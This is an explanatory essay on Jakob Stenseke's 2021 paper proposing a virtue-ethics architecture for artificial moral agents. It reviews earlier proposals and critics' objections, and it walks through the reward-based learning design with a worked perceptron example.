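# Jakob Stenseke's "Artificial virtuous agents: from theory to machine implementation"

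## Machine ethics, virtue ethics and the gap the paper set out to fill

Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021) is about how to build machines that act morally. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, argues that virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, can guide their design. He sketches an architecture in which a program acquires character traits through training, using a reward signal that stands in for human flourishing. The paper belongs to machine ethics, a small field between computer science and moral philosophy. When Stenseke wrote it, several authors in the field had recommended virtue ethics for machines, but almost nobody had used it to build anything.

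### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics tries to build ethics into AI systems themselves, whereas much of AI ethics concerns the people who make and use them. Its goal is an artificial moral agent, a program or robot that acts morally or at least avoids acting immorally. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) use this distinction in choosing which systems to count in their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. An aircraft autopilot is an implicit ethical agent. It brings passengers down safely because its designers cared about safety, but it has no moral information to work with. An explicit ethical agent, the kind machine ethicists want to build, has moral premises or moral reasoning in its program and uses them to decide what to do.

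Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), reviews the dispute over whether moral machines should be built. Supporters say that self-driving cars and care robots will inevitably end up in morally loaded situations, so they should be prepared for them. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins replied in 2019 that a heart monitor also works amid life-and-death decisions, yet it needs no sense of right and wrong. It should report accurately and leave the decisions to the doctors. Stenseke sees merit on both sides, and answers that nobody can judge whether moral machines are desirable without a clearer idea of which ones are possible. This answer favours his own work, since he proposes a design for such machines, but it is hard to see how the debate could get far without one. In the 2021 paper he had dealt with the question more quickly, writing that it was "hard to question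 the urgent need" for machines that take ethics into account.

Most builders of explicit agents have started from either deontology, which judges an action by whether it keeps to certain duties or rules, or consequentialism, which judges it by its outcome, usually by how much well-being it produces. Both have obvious counterparts in software. A duty resembles an if-then statement, and an instruction to maximise well-being resembles an objective function, the quantity that an optimisation program tries to make as large as possible. Two programs that Anderson and colleagues described in 2004 show how directly a theory can be turned into a program. Jeremy, based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, calculates a utility for each option and picks the highest. W.D., based on the duties listed by W. D. Ross, asks the user to score how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and picks the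 action with the best weighted sum.

Rules grow longer with every exception and can conflict, and outcomes are hard to predict and even harder to quantify, but a programmer implementing either theory at least knows where to begin. She doesn't know where to begin with virtue ethics, for reasons that Tolmeijer and colleagues list. It is unclear what a machine's character would be. A single good action doesn't prove virtue, because the reasons behind it matter. Someone also has to decide which virtues matter most and who is fit to serve as a role model.

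Stenseke accepts that rules and utilities are easier to program, but thinks builders lose something by choosing them. "Behind rules and utility-functions, there is no moral character to speak of," he writes, and he adds that they involve no learning or adaptation either. His point about character is harder to answer than his point about learning, which goes too far. The survey includes a program by Anderson and Anderson that infers ethical principles from example cases, and a consequentialist agent by Abel and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning.

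### A rescue on the subway

An example from Tolmeijer and colleagues shows what virtue ethics adds. Some teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway, and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because she spared the man pain and humiliation, which outweigh the teenagers' amusement. A deontologist approves because she followed the duty to help people in distress. A virtue ethicist approves because she showed courage and benevolence. All three praise the same act but disagree about what makes it good, so an onlooker could not tell from her behaviour which theory she holds.

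In the human sense, a virtue is a stable disposition to act well, so the woman would do much the same next week on another train. Stenseke, following the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, says that a courageous person takes the risk because that is what courageous people do, not because a rule demands it or because she has worked out the best result. Courage also lies between two faults, an idea known as the golden mean. A coward would have stared at her phone, and a reckless person might have started a fight she could not win.

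Good intentions would not have been enough, since a child in the same carriage might have wanted to help just as much without knowing how. The woman has seen quarrels before and handled some of them badly, so she can tell whether to speak to the teenagers, sit down beside the man or fetch the driver. The Greek word for this is phronesis, practical wisdom gained from experience. Aristotle observed that young people can be good at geometry and still lack practical wisdom, because it concerns particular facts and it takes years to learn enough of them. The philosopher Julia Annas compares becoming virtuous to learning a practical skill, such as playing the piano.

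For Aristotle, the reason to have such traits is eudaimonia, which translators render as happiness, well-being or flourishing. Berberich and Diepold (2018) point out in *The Virtuous Machine* that "happiness" is misleading, because eudaimonia means a successful conduct of life and not a pleasant feeling. The rescuer may have a miserable evening, but her courage is still one of the traits that a life needs to go well.

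The passenger across the aisle watches the woman, admires her and resolves to be more like her. For him she is a moral exemplar, a person whose conduct or character others copy in order to become better. Linda Zagzebski has built a version of virtue ethics on this figure. On her account, people pick out exemplars through the emotion of admiration rather than starting with a definition of courage, and "courage" means whatever quality those exemplars have.

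### Why learning machines looked like a match

Two techniques from computer science, reinforcement learning and neural networks, made all this look closer to engineering. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action that changes its surroundings, then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, so that rewarded actions become more likely. A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training changes the weights until the network gives good answers, and no programmer writes down the rule that the network ends up following. Connectionism is the theory that such networks can also explain mental phenomena.

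In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach gave machine ethics its standard terms for two approaches to design. A top-down design starts from principles or values that people program in, while a bottom-up design lets behaviour form through learning from cases. Virtue ethics seems well suited to the bottom-up approach because it stresses habit and experience, and Stenseke lists its affinity with connectionism as one of four advantages he claims for the theory.

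Berberich and Diepold had already compared machine learning with virtue ethics in detail. Machine learning improves performance of a task through experience, as Aristotle's learner improves her virtues, so the two coincide if the task is acting virtuously. Berberich and Diepold notice that reinforcement learning also resembles utilitarianism, since both maximise an expected quantity, but they reply that utilitarianism makes no provision for a learning process. This reply is rather weak. Machine learning does fit virtue ethics, but it also fits utilitarianism, because a utilitarian has to find out what her actions lead to and can hardly do so except through experience.

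### Five earlier proposals

The idea of a virtuous machine was twenty years old when Stenseke wrote. In 2001 Coleman proposed that designers look for an "android arete", arete being the Greek word for virtue or excellence. In Coleman's view, the traits that make an artificial agent excellent need not be those that make a human being excellent. Coleman also held that all of an agent's actions aim at a single end, and that the virtues are the traits that help to reach it. Stenseke adopts both ideas without objection, but finds that Coleman's work, like the rest of this small literature, lacks details of implementation.

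Howard and Muntean came closer to an implementation in 2017. They treated virtues as dispositions that a system refines by learning moral patterns in data, much as an organism adapts to its environment. They proposed to evolve such systems from a population of neural networks by varying the networks' wiring, weights and ways of learning, keeping the fittest, and repeating until one emerges with a small set of virtues that solves enough moral problems. They reported partial results from an experiment in which networks learned to detect irregularities in moral data. Stenseke objects that the details are missing, that it is unclear what the agents would do beyond classifying cases, and above all that the plan is infeasible, because searching so many possible networks would in effect need infinite computing power. He offers no calculation to support the claim about computing power, and he grants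 that evolved networks had done well in limited applications. He also worries that moral excellence might never emerge however long the search ran, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing power.

Berberich and Diepold chose reinforcement learning instead of evolution. They named three sources from which a machine could get a moral reward function: other people's negative reactions when it behaves badly, its own reflection on past actions, for which it can scold or praise itself, and its observation of moral exemplars. They put great weight on the exemplars and argued that imitating them could solve the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match complex human values that nobody can fully spell out. They proposed first building a cognitive architecture able to form dispositions, then an environment in which it could form the right ones. Stenseke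 agrees that reinforcement learning is the most appealing method, but objects that they broadly outline the features such an agent might have without detailing how to build it.

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, also centres on the exemplar, but it uses logic rather than neural networks. They began to express Zagzebski's theory in a formal language with operators for belief, desire, intention and obligation. In the version they set out to formalise, one agent sees another perform an action, feels admiration, and then studies the other to learn its traits. They wanted the learner to pick up traits, not just single actions, from a few observations. They called the result "embryonic" and said they were not recommending virtue ethics over its rivals.

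Stenseke argues that the model by Govindarajulu and colleagues rests on consequentialism rather than virtue ethics. In the model, admiration means approving of somebody else's praiseworthy action, and approval depends on whether the action led to positive or negative utility. He is right about the mechanism, since Govindarajulu and colleagues write that their account of admiration "requires a notion of utility for states of the world". Whether this makes the model as a whole consequentialist is less clear, because the utility triggers an emotion, and what the agent goes on to learn is still a trait.

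In 2016, Thornton and colleagues worked on a more tangible problem, the control of automated vehicles. Their software treats duties as constraints on the vehicle and consequences as costs to minimise. It represents virtue ethics with "virtue weights", which adjust how strongly those costs and constraints apply according to the vehicle's role in society. For example, an ambulance with a dying passenger may run a red light that a taxi must stop at. Stenseke likes this approach because it shows how an engineer can express character as a set of weights suited to a role. He extends the analogy in his own design and does not criticise the original. But virtue only supplements the rules and costs in that system, and the vehicle does not acquire its character from experience. Tolmeijer and colleagues class the system as top-down, with optimisation as its only technique.

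### How empty was the field?

Stenseke relies on the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues to show the size of the gap. He reports in a footnote that it covered more than 50 implementations of machine ethics and found none with virtue ethics as its main focus. His number is slightly off, since Tolmeijer and colleagues count 49 papers describing 48 machines, but they did find that "pure virtue ethics is not used at all". Their classification has fifteen entries under deontology and nine under consequentialism. Only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning techniques, so an agent that learned its virtues would have been unusual in both its ethical theory and its reliance on learning.

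The survey's count of zero covers only systems based purely on virtue ethics that somebody had built or had described in enough detail to build. Because the survey left out purely theoretical work, the count doesn't measure how much had been written on the subject. The survey lists Howard and Muntean's work as a hybrid of virtue ethics and particularism, the view that moral judgement must go case by case without general principles. It places the work of Thornton and colleagues among frameworks that can accommodate several theories, along with a 2007 program by Ganascia that models both Aristotelian and Kantian ethics. It classes Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of moral reasoning as consequentialist, although some readers consider it virtue ethics. The survey therefore included systems with elements of virtue ethics but no machine built around character, and Stenseke could still write in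 his thesis that there had been almost no technical work on the matter before his own.

### The paper and its aim

The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 29 May 2021 and accepted it on 15 November. Lund University added it to its publication database a month later, but the journal did not include it in an issue until 2023 (volume 38, number 4), so the article is dated as either 2021 or 2023. The university's record and the thesis both list it as Stenseke (2023).

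The paper aims to show how virtue ethics can go "all the way from theory to machine implementation", but it stops short of implementation. It is a conceptual work with no code or experiment, and Stenseke says he does not mean to provide a detailed implementation. By the standard he applies to Howard and Muntean, or to Berberich and Diepold, he falls short too. He makes a more modest advance on their work by specifying what each part of the agent does and how the parts connect, in enough detail for a programmer to start work. He began that work himself in a simulation published in 2022. The two articles became Papers II and III of the seven in his thesis, which he defended at Lund in April 2025.

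## Whether a machine can have virtues: Stenseke's case and his opponents'

Stenseke claims that virtue ethics has four advantages as a guide to building moral machines: it attends to character, makes learning from experience central, fits neural networks, and treats morality as part of general competence. He admits that a machine that fully realized all four would have to be more or less a virtuous human being, which nobody can build. His case therefore depends on how much of the benefit a simpler machine could retain, and his opponents think it would retain very little.

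### Four advantages

The argument from character starts with the gap between how people think they should act and how they do act. Emotions, hormones and even gut bacteria contribute to this gap. Stenseke's example is hunger, which makes people angry for no good reason. An ethics of character can account for everything that disposes a person to act, including these influences, which an ethics of principles leaves out. Machines don't get hungry, so this good point about human psychology applies less well to them.

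Learning matters because real moral problems hardly ever repeat exactly and rarely resemble the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. An agent that learns from particular cases can pick up social norms too subtle for anyone to write down, and can adapt when those norms change. This flexibility is also dangerous, because an agent that conforms to the customs around it will conform to cruel ones too. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, a defence of virtuous robots, points out that a robot may form bad habits if its training data contain prejudices.

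The fit with neural networks is partly a practical advantage. By 2021 they had become the dominant tool in AI, so a builder of virtuous machines could use methods that already worked in translation and medical diagnosis. Builders who follow rival theories can use them too, as Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) concede in a note to *Artificial virtue*. They add that if nobody could see how a trained utilitarian or Kantian machine applied its principles, it would look much like an agent that had acquired virtues.

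Stenseke's most useful argument for an engineer is that acting well requires competence. A self-driving car with faulty brakes cannot avoid certain collisions, even if its control system gives all the right commands, and a brave person who can't swim cannot rescue anyone from the sea. Plato and Aristotle thought of a virtue as whatever makes a thing good at its function, as sharpness does for a knife. A companion robot for the elderly and a self-driving car therefore need different virtues, and installing the same "generic moral module" in both would be a mistake. But competence isn't enough for acting well, because somebody still has to decide which functions are worth serving. In setting out this objection, Okamoto says that even an excellent hammer is not an ethically excellent one.

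### Rules that nobody can write down

Uncodifiability is the claim that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person would do. One reason is that "courage" and "fairness" are thick concepts, terms that describe and evaluate at the same time. Anyone who calls a rescue courageous means that it was risky and that the risk was worth taking. A programmer can list the risks, but the list won't show which were worth taking, and the features that matter change from case to case. Some virtue ethicists, including John McDowell, accept uncodifiability and think it unrealistic to ask for a code. Even Govindarajulu and colleagues began by conceding that it was unclear whether any version of virtue ethics was rigorous enough for engineers.

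Stenseke considers the argument that no machine can compute virtue because machines follow rules and a virtuous person does not. He replies with an analogy to the brain. A neuron follows a very simple rule, firing fully if stimulation passes a threshold and otherwise not at all. Yet some 86 billion neurons support the thinking of a person who acts virtuously, and she doesn't follow rules in the way her neurons do. An artificial network also consists of units that obey simple rules, so the behaviour of the whole network need not be rule-following in that narrow sense either.

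The reply defeats the short argument, which wrongly infers something about the whole machine from a fact about its parts, but does not show that a machine can compute virtue. To show that, Stenseke also needs the premise that an artificial network can do whatever a brain does when a person judges well. He mostly assumes this by taking connectionism as his starting point.

Much also depends on what Stenseke's opponents mean by a rule. If they mean only that no person could write out a usable moral code, their objection doesn't apply to a trained network, because nobody writes its weights by hand. If they mean that no mechanical procedure of any length could reach the right answers, their objection rules out networks as well as rulebooks, because a trained network still calculates its outputs from its inputs and weights. The analogy with neurons then helps only if the brain is itself such a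 procedure. The complaints about thick concepts and changing cases support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one, so a virtuous machine remains possible, though nobody has proved it.

Rosalind Hursthouse has a different answer to the charge that virtue ethics gives no guidance. On her account, an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. Each virtue then yields an instruction, such as "do what is courageous", and each vice a prohibition, such as "don't be greedy". These rules can guide a person who already has some idea of what courage is, but they were little help to a programmer in 2021, because a machine can't follow them until it can recognise courage and greed.

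Stenseke thinks his agents can do without decision procedures. A robot lifeguard with the right disposition would save a swimmer without deliberating, and he finds it absurd to imagine a procedure with "feel brave" as one of its steps. "A character is not a decision-procedure," he writes. This is a reasonable point about what deserves praise in the lifeguard, but the robot's software would still be a procedure, and somebody would have to get it right.

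Stenseke had a further reason for starting with simple learners instead of Hursthouse's rules. He wrote that no AI system could understand rich contexts, disentangle value-laden terms or follow commonsense psychology. That premise no longer holds. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey by Aharoni and colleagues of 286 participants, chosen to represent US adults by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read ten pairs of answers explaining why an action was morally right or wrong, with one answer in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, although they could tell which were the machine's about 80% of the time.

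A program that can do this is handling value-laden terms, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. But the participants judged only paragraphs, not conduct, and people can write movingly about honesty and still lie. The survey is therefore evidence that a machine can use moral words well, but hardly any evidence about its character.

The change makes thick concepts look like less of an obstacle to Stenseke's project than he feared. But it also leaves less reason to begin with small networks that have no prior knowledge, because a model that can already identify whether an unfamiliar act is greedy can take "don't be greedy" as an instruction. *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, recommends governing AIs such as Claude by virtues rather than rules.

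### What a machine would lack

In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) accept that a machine might behave as a virtuous person would, but deny that this would make it virtuous. Following Aristotle, they say that a virtuous person performs the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way. AI has no feelings, so it fails this requirement, but they expect supporters of moral machines to call the requirement too human-centred. They therefore set feelings aside and argue that a machine still could not act rightly, act for the right reasons or properly grasp the circumstances.

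Constantinescu and Crisp imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A passer-by might push the child clear, and so might a stone rolling down a hillside, though the stone intends nothing. They think a robot with the general task of protecting children's lives, which has to work out for itself what to do, is more like the passer-by than the stone. But Aristotle says that to act virtuously, an agent must also know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unshakeable character. Constantinescu and Crisp allow that AI may meet the first two conditions now or soon, but they say it cannot have a firm character, because character belongs to a life as a whole.

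This is an odd place to draw the line. Firmness looks like the easiest of these conditions for a machine to meet, because a network's weights stay fixed after training and engineers can test whether it behaves consistently in unfamiliar situations. Constantinescu and Crisp also grant that AI could choose an act for its own sake but argue that it could not act for the right reasons, and it is hard to see how both could be true.

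The opponents' argument about inner life is better. A self-controlled person does the right thing against her inclinations, while a virtuous person does it gladly. The two may behave identically, so the difference must be internal. A machine that arrives at the same act by calculation is neither glad nor reluctant. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes the same point and adds that machines, by design, lack the felt experience required to act for the right reasons.

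Constantinescu and Crisp hold that practical wisdom comes from living through real situations. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but there is no agreed body of moral truths from which a network could learn ethics. They compare the learning that Berberich and Diepold propose to training a dog with rewards. The comparison applies equally to Stenseke's agents, whose virtues form through reward.

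Stenseke had conceded much of this a year earlier. He sorts the missing capacities into rationality, autonomy and consciousness. AI programs pursue goals without reflecting on them as a rational person can. A helicopter that flies itself to a destination is autonomous in an engineer's sense but not in Kant's, because it did not choose the destination and could not have refused to go. Consciousness is still puzzling, and it is hard to see how anything could have ideas of good and bad if nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

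Stenseke thinks we can't build these capacities in the near term and don't understand them well enough to judge whether we should. A conscious machine might suffer, for example. He instead asks only for functions that suit a machine's role: pursuing goals without self-reflection, acting autonomously while letting a human operator step in, and using reward signals that function as preferences without causing pain. He thinks designers should ask what a robot chauffeur or robot doctor's assistant may properly do, and leave aside whether it is really a moral agent.

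Ryan Tonkens argued that building a truly autonomous virtuous machine would wrong the machine. Okamoto illustrates the argument with Tonkens's example of a robotic clown that invents new acts, treats its audience kindly and is generous to its colleagues, but is not free to resign. If the clown has enough autonomy to be virtuous, keeping it in the circus is close to slavery, so a virtuous engineer would not build it.

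Okamoto replies that a robot needs only "virtual virtues", which would serve the people its actions affect, whereas human virtues serve the happiness of the person who has them. Love of All Wisdom similarly holds that AIs need generosity and honesty but not mindfulness or zest. *Virtues for AI* also calls for new "artificial virtues", because AI systems are built so differently from people. This approach avoids the clown problem as long as the robot has no interests of its own. It also gives up Aristotle's idea that virtues are good for whoever has them. Stenseke gives up the same idea when he lets designers choose the reward that stands in for flourishing.

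Do such functional substitutes resemble the human qualities closely enough to share their names? In his 2025 thesis, Stenseke accepts that some readers will find it "extremely provocative" to describe flourishing or practical wisdom in computational terms. He answers that this objection misses the point, because he was offering an adaptable blueprint for machines that could fill morally significant roles, where it is desirable for machines to fill them, rather than a recipe for artificial humans.

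That is a fair answer to the complaint that the machines aren't really virtuous, but it weakens his earlier case. The four advantages mostly describe what is good about human virtue. If the resemblance doesn't matter, he cannot assume that his machines share them, and has to show that they learn and adapt better than machines built on a rival theory.

The thesis also contains material for a reply to Constantinescu and Crisp, though Stenseke doesn't press it. He cites psychological studies suggesting that people have little insight into why they act, and that they often judge moral questions by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards. If acting for the right reasons requires a clear view of one's own motives, many people fail too. Relying on quick intuition would not by itself disqualify them, since Constantinescu and Crisp describe practical wisdom as close to automatic.

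In practice, the two sides differ over which jobs to give robots. Constantinescu and Crisp conclude that society should put robots in social roles with caution or not at all, because such roles require understanding ambiguous situations. Stenseke would decide role by role. His approach seems more sensible, since a robot that carries trays needs far less judgement than one that comforts the bereaved. But it does little to justify the more demanding roles he has in mind, such as teaching.

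### Whether people see character in machines

Stenseke also suggests that a machine might gain a place in the moral community if people were willing to see it as having a character. He relies on an experiment by Gamez and colleagues, who wrote fifteen short scenarios, three for each of five areas of virtue: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. Each scenario had four versions, in which the main character, JD, was either a human or an AI program and behaved either well or badly. In one scenario, JD recruits for a company and tells applicants either that applying doesn't guarantee them the job or that it does. Participants judged how virtuous or vicious JD was. They attributed virtue and vice to the AI, but less strongly than to the human.

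Some of the scenarios don't suit a machine well. In one about fear, JD leads a police team against a gunman, and an immediate raid would save the most lives but would probably harm JD. A human officer could be injured or killed in a raid, but it is unclear what a "command bot" stands to lose. People might rate its courage lower only because it seemed to be risking less. The scenario about a dishonest recruiter is a clearer test, because a false promise misleads the applicants whether a person or a machine makes it.

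The same team looked for an explanation in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021). They ran two experiments, with 613 and 584 participants, and again found weaker character judgements of AI. The difference depended on how much of a mind people perceived in JD. Perceived experience, such as emotions and sensations, explained more of it than perceived agency, such as intentions. Participants seem to have been reluctant to attribute virtue to AI for much the same reason as Constantinescu and Crisp, who think that inner states matter.

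People may still hold a machine responsible. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that participants rated ChatGPT as no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock, but judged a Tesla Full Self-Driving car to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. These ratings matter if a machine's membership of the moral community depends on how people relate to it. They can't show that the machine has virtues because, as Constantinescu and Crisp warn, people readily project feelings and intentions onto machines.

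### Bauer's utilitarian rival

In 2020 William Bauer argued that a utilitarian machine could capture the most important features of a virtuous one and do more. He was criticising Howard and Muntean, since Stenseke's paper had not yet appeared. Bauer's machine works on two levels: it follows established moral rules in ordinary cases and calculates utilities when the rules conflict. He gives four reasons for preferring it, and Stenseke replies to each.

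Bauer says that conditional rules can serve the same purpose as character traits. A machine that follows the rule "if someone is in danger and you can help, help" will do much of what a courageous one would. Stenseke answers that traits are for situations in which simple rules do not apply. This would be a good objection to a machine that had only rules, but it doesn't address the machine Bauer proposed, which also has a utility calculator and might, he allows, find new rules with the help of neural networks.

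Bauer's complaint that "virtue" is an intangible concept that obscures the design is weaker, because the definition Stenseke takes from Coleman ties each virtue to a specified goal and is clear enough to program. Bauer might still say that the word, defined this way, adds little.

A utilitarian machine can also start out with widely accepted rules, such as human rights and legal codes. A reader commenting on the Love of All Wisdom post noted that people need virtues but also live under laws. Stenseke replies that learning is the most effective way to get AI to apply general rules appropriately, and that designers can build agreed values into the agent's goal if someone can formalise them. This is his weakest reply, because he offers no evidence that learning works best, and formalising the values is the hard part. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, while a rule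 against torture can apply from the first day. Elsewhere in the paper, he lets designers fix a virtue's response where one action is always right, which amounts to preloading a rule.

Finally, Bauer argues that a machine which follows moral rules would behave better than people typically do, whereas one modelled on human behaviour would not. Stenseke agrees that imitation isn't enough, and says this is why his agents learn from progress towards a goal. That answers the objection for his own design, though a badly chosen goal could still make an agent behave worse than most people. Learning from a goal also raises the suspicion that his theory is really a form of consequentialism, which he has to address separately.

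Stenseke concludes that Bauer is "misguided on all four points", and he is right about two of them, the obscurity of virtue and the limits of imitation. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares Bauer's machine with Howard and Muntean's and finds crucial problems in both. Stenseke also says that virtue ethics is not superior in every way, and that a truly virtuous machine would also have to follow moral rules and be sensitive to consequences. He recommends a hybrid of the three theories, with virtue ethics supplying the overall plan. Bauer's machine already combines rules with consequences, so the two designs are closer than either man's criticisms suggest.

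## How the proposed agent works: reward first, exemplars second

Stenseke's agent learns its virtues mainly from a reward signal that tracks its progress towards a goal its developers choose. Earlier proposals had relied heavily on machines imitating virtuous people. Stenseke keeps imitation but makes it optional, because a machine that copies virtuous people needs some way to identify them, and people disagree about who is virtuous.

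### Who counts as virtuous?

Designers who rely on imitation don't have to list the virtues or define what is good, because the machine copies somebody who already has the virtues. They can also control what the machine learns by choosing whom it copies. Berberich and Diepold recommend inverse reinforcement learning for this. A program infers the reward function that best explains a person's behaviour, and the machine then trains on that reward.

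Someone still has to choose the exemplar, and Govindarajulu and colleagues base this choice on admiration. In their formal model, a learner treats another agent as an exemplar once it has admired that agent a set number of times, and an agent counts as virtuous if enough others treat it as an exemplar. Virtue then depends on how many others admire an agent, so a swindler whose victims think well of him could qualify.

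In his thesis, Stenseke tells a story about a robot called AristoMatic, which tries to learn courage by copying reckless thrill-seekers. When a building catches fire, it rushes in without proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way. The robot would need to know much of what it was trying to learn about courage before it could tell brave people from thrill-seekers.

Berberich and Diepold have trouble finding suitable people too. They consider training machines on records of the lives of saints and heroes, but think these records are too few and describe situations too unlike modern ones. They suggest instead collecting examples of how ordinary people behave in test situations. They admit that these people would not always act well, but expect them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

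Stenseke starts from Coleman's idea that virtues serve a single end. If the end is to increase some moral good X, a virtue is any trait that helps the agent increase X. This avoids the circularity of defining virtues as the qualities of virtuous people. In machine learning terms, the end becomes a reward function. Stenseke calls this a "top-down backdoor", in which developers specify a value and the agent learns from experience how to serve it.

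Berberich and Diepold also wanted a eudaimonic reward, but they said the major challenge was specifying it exactly, and they turned to exemplars for help. Stenseke starts with the reward instead. People still have to decide who is good if they rely on exemplars, or what is good if they define a reward, and both questions are hard. Stenseke's approach has the advantage that developers must state their answer openly, where others can criticise it.

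### E-type and e-value

Stenseke splits flourishing into two parts so that a computer can use it. The e-type is the kind of goal or value the agent pursues, and the e-value is a number that measures how much of it the agent has attained. An e-type must refer to something the agent can identify and measure, and the agent's actions must be able to raise or lower the e-value.

One of Stenseke's examples is a preference for receiving praise and avoiding blame. The agent's e-value rises when others praise it and falls when they blame it, so it needs some way of telling the two apart. In another example, an agent with a selfish e-type gains e-value by getting more of a resource such as food, even by begging or stealing, while an agent with a selfless e-type gains e-value by giving the resource away.

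Stenseke deliberately doesn't say which e-type is right. He wants a placeholder that developers can fill differently for different roles, and he doubts that any machine of the time could grasp human flourishing, which may depend on anything from a person's health to how the local football team is doing. Leaving the e-type open makes the design flexible, but nothing in the design makes the agent good, since an agent trained on the selfish e-type has the same architecture as one trained on the selfless e-type.

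### From a shout to a lesson

The architecture is easiest to follow through a single case. Suppose a robot lifeguard with the praise-and-blame e-type hears a swimmer shout.

1. The input parsing network classifies the situation. It has to recognise that the shout calls for moral action at all, and that the relevant virtue is courage rather than, say, honesty. Developers can train it by supervised learning, in which people label many example scenes and the network learns to reproduce the labels.
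2. The courage network receives the details and selects an action. Each virtue has its own network, which may be a single unit if there are only two possible actions, or a deep network if there are many.
3. The robot carries out the action. It might swim out, throw a lifebelt or stay where it is.
4. The outcome network classifies what happens next. If people on the beach cheer, it should register praise. Developers can train this network on labelled reactions.
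5. The eudaimonic reward function checks whether the outcome has raised or lowered the robot's e-value.
6. The learning system, which is Stenseke's counterpart of phronesis, adjusts the courage network. A rise in e-value makes the same action more likely in similar situations, and a fall makes it less likely.
7. The robot can also learn by observing other agents, including moral exemplars.

The sixth step is difficult because the agent can't tell from a bad outcome alone which part of it was at fault. The courage network may have misjudged the risk, or the input network may have sent it a situation that needed a different virtue. Stenseke suggests that exceptionally negative feedback may mean the input network was at fault. This is only a rough guide, since a small misjudgement of risk at sea can also end very badly.

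The learning system can improve between emergencies. An agent that stores its past situations, actions and rewards could search them for patterns, which Stenseke calls retrospective reflection. It could also rehearse imaginary situations and learn from the simulated results. Developers could breed agents by letting those with the highest e-values reproduce with small mutations.

### A virtue with one weight

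The simplest virtue in the design is a perceptron, a single artificial unit that chooses between two actions. It multiplies an input x by a weight w, adds a constant b called the bias, and acts if the result is above zero:

w·x + b > 0

Let x measure how much danger the swimmer seems to be in, and let the action be a rescue attempt. The numbers are illustrative because Stenseke's 2021 paper gives no rule for how much a weight should change. With x = 0.6, w = 0.5 and b = −0.4, the sum is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the robot does not help. The bystanders blame it, its e-value falls, and the learning system raises w to 0.7. The next time a swimmer is in the same danger, the sum is 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02, and the robot helps.

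The lesson also carries over to other cases. Before it, the robot would have helped only if the danger signal was above 0.8, but now it helps whenever the signal is above about 0.57. In a later paper, *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave his agents a fixed learning rate of 0.1, at which a change of 0.2 would take two lessons.

A selfish e-type would train the same unit in the opposite direction. If the robot values only its own safety, a risky rescue lowers its e-value, and the learning system might cut w from 0.7 back to 0.5. The sum then returns to −0.10 and the robot stays on the beach. The diagram still labels the unit "courage", although it has now been trained to leave people to drown. A developer can therefore use the virtue names to identify what each unit is for, but not to judge whether the agent has the virtue.

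Stenseke compares this kind of unit to the golden mean, since its weight can settle somewhere between cowardice and recklessness. But nothing in the unit itself makes the weight settle in the right place. If the crowd praises every rescue attempt, however foolish, the weight will keep rising. At w = 1, the top of the range in Stenseke's illustration, the robot would dive in whenever the danger signal was above 0.4. It will learn moderation only if the feedback punishes rashness as well as cowardice.

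A second input for the danger to the robot itself, with a negative weight, would also help. Even then, a perceptron can only draw a straight line between the cases where the robot should act and those where it should hold back. A deep network can learn more complicated boundaries and choose among many actions, but it is harder to train. If a robot with two options is blamed for staying on the beach, it can learn to try the other one, but a robot with fifty options learns only that one of them was bad.

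### When virtues disagree

An agent's virtues can conflict, for example when telling someone a painful truth would be honest but not compassionate. Stenseke offers several ways to settle such conflicts. The easiest is to compare weights. For example, an agent with a fairness weight of 0.6 and a selfishness weight of 0.4 would give food to a beggar. Developers could also rank the virtues in advance, train the input network to send each situation to the most suitable virtue, or build hybrid virtues that respond to several aspects of a situation at once.

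Stenseke concludes too quickly that conflicts between virtues raise no serious concerns, since there are many practical ways to resolve them. If honesty has a weight of 0.6 and compassion 0.4, an agent that only compares weights will choose honesty every time, whether the truth is mildly embarrassing or devastating. A fixed ranking has the same defect. Training the input network is more promising, but the people who label the training scenes then have to decide when compassion matters more than honesty, which is the sort of judgement that practical wisdom is supposed to supply. He was more cautious in 2022, when he listed the satisfactory handling of conflicts among his framework's assumptions. He also acknowledged that his simulation avoided the issue by linking each type of input to only one virtue.

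### Exemplars without admiration

In Stenseke's design, agent X takes agent Y as a moral exemplar if they have the same e-type and Y has a higher e-value. That is, X imitates agents that have the same goal and have been better at achieving it. X doesn't need to feel admiration or have a list of virtues.

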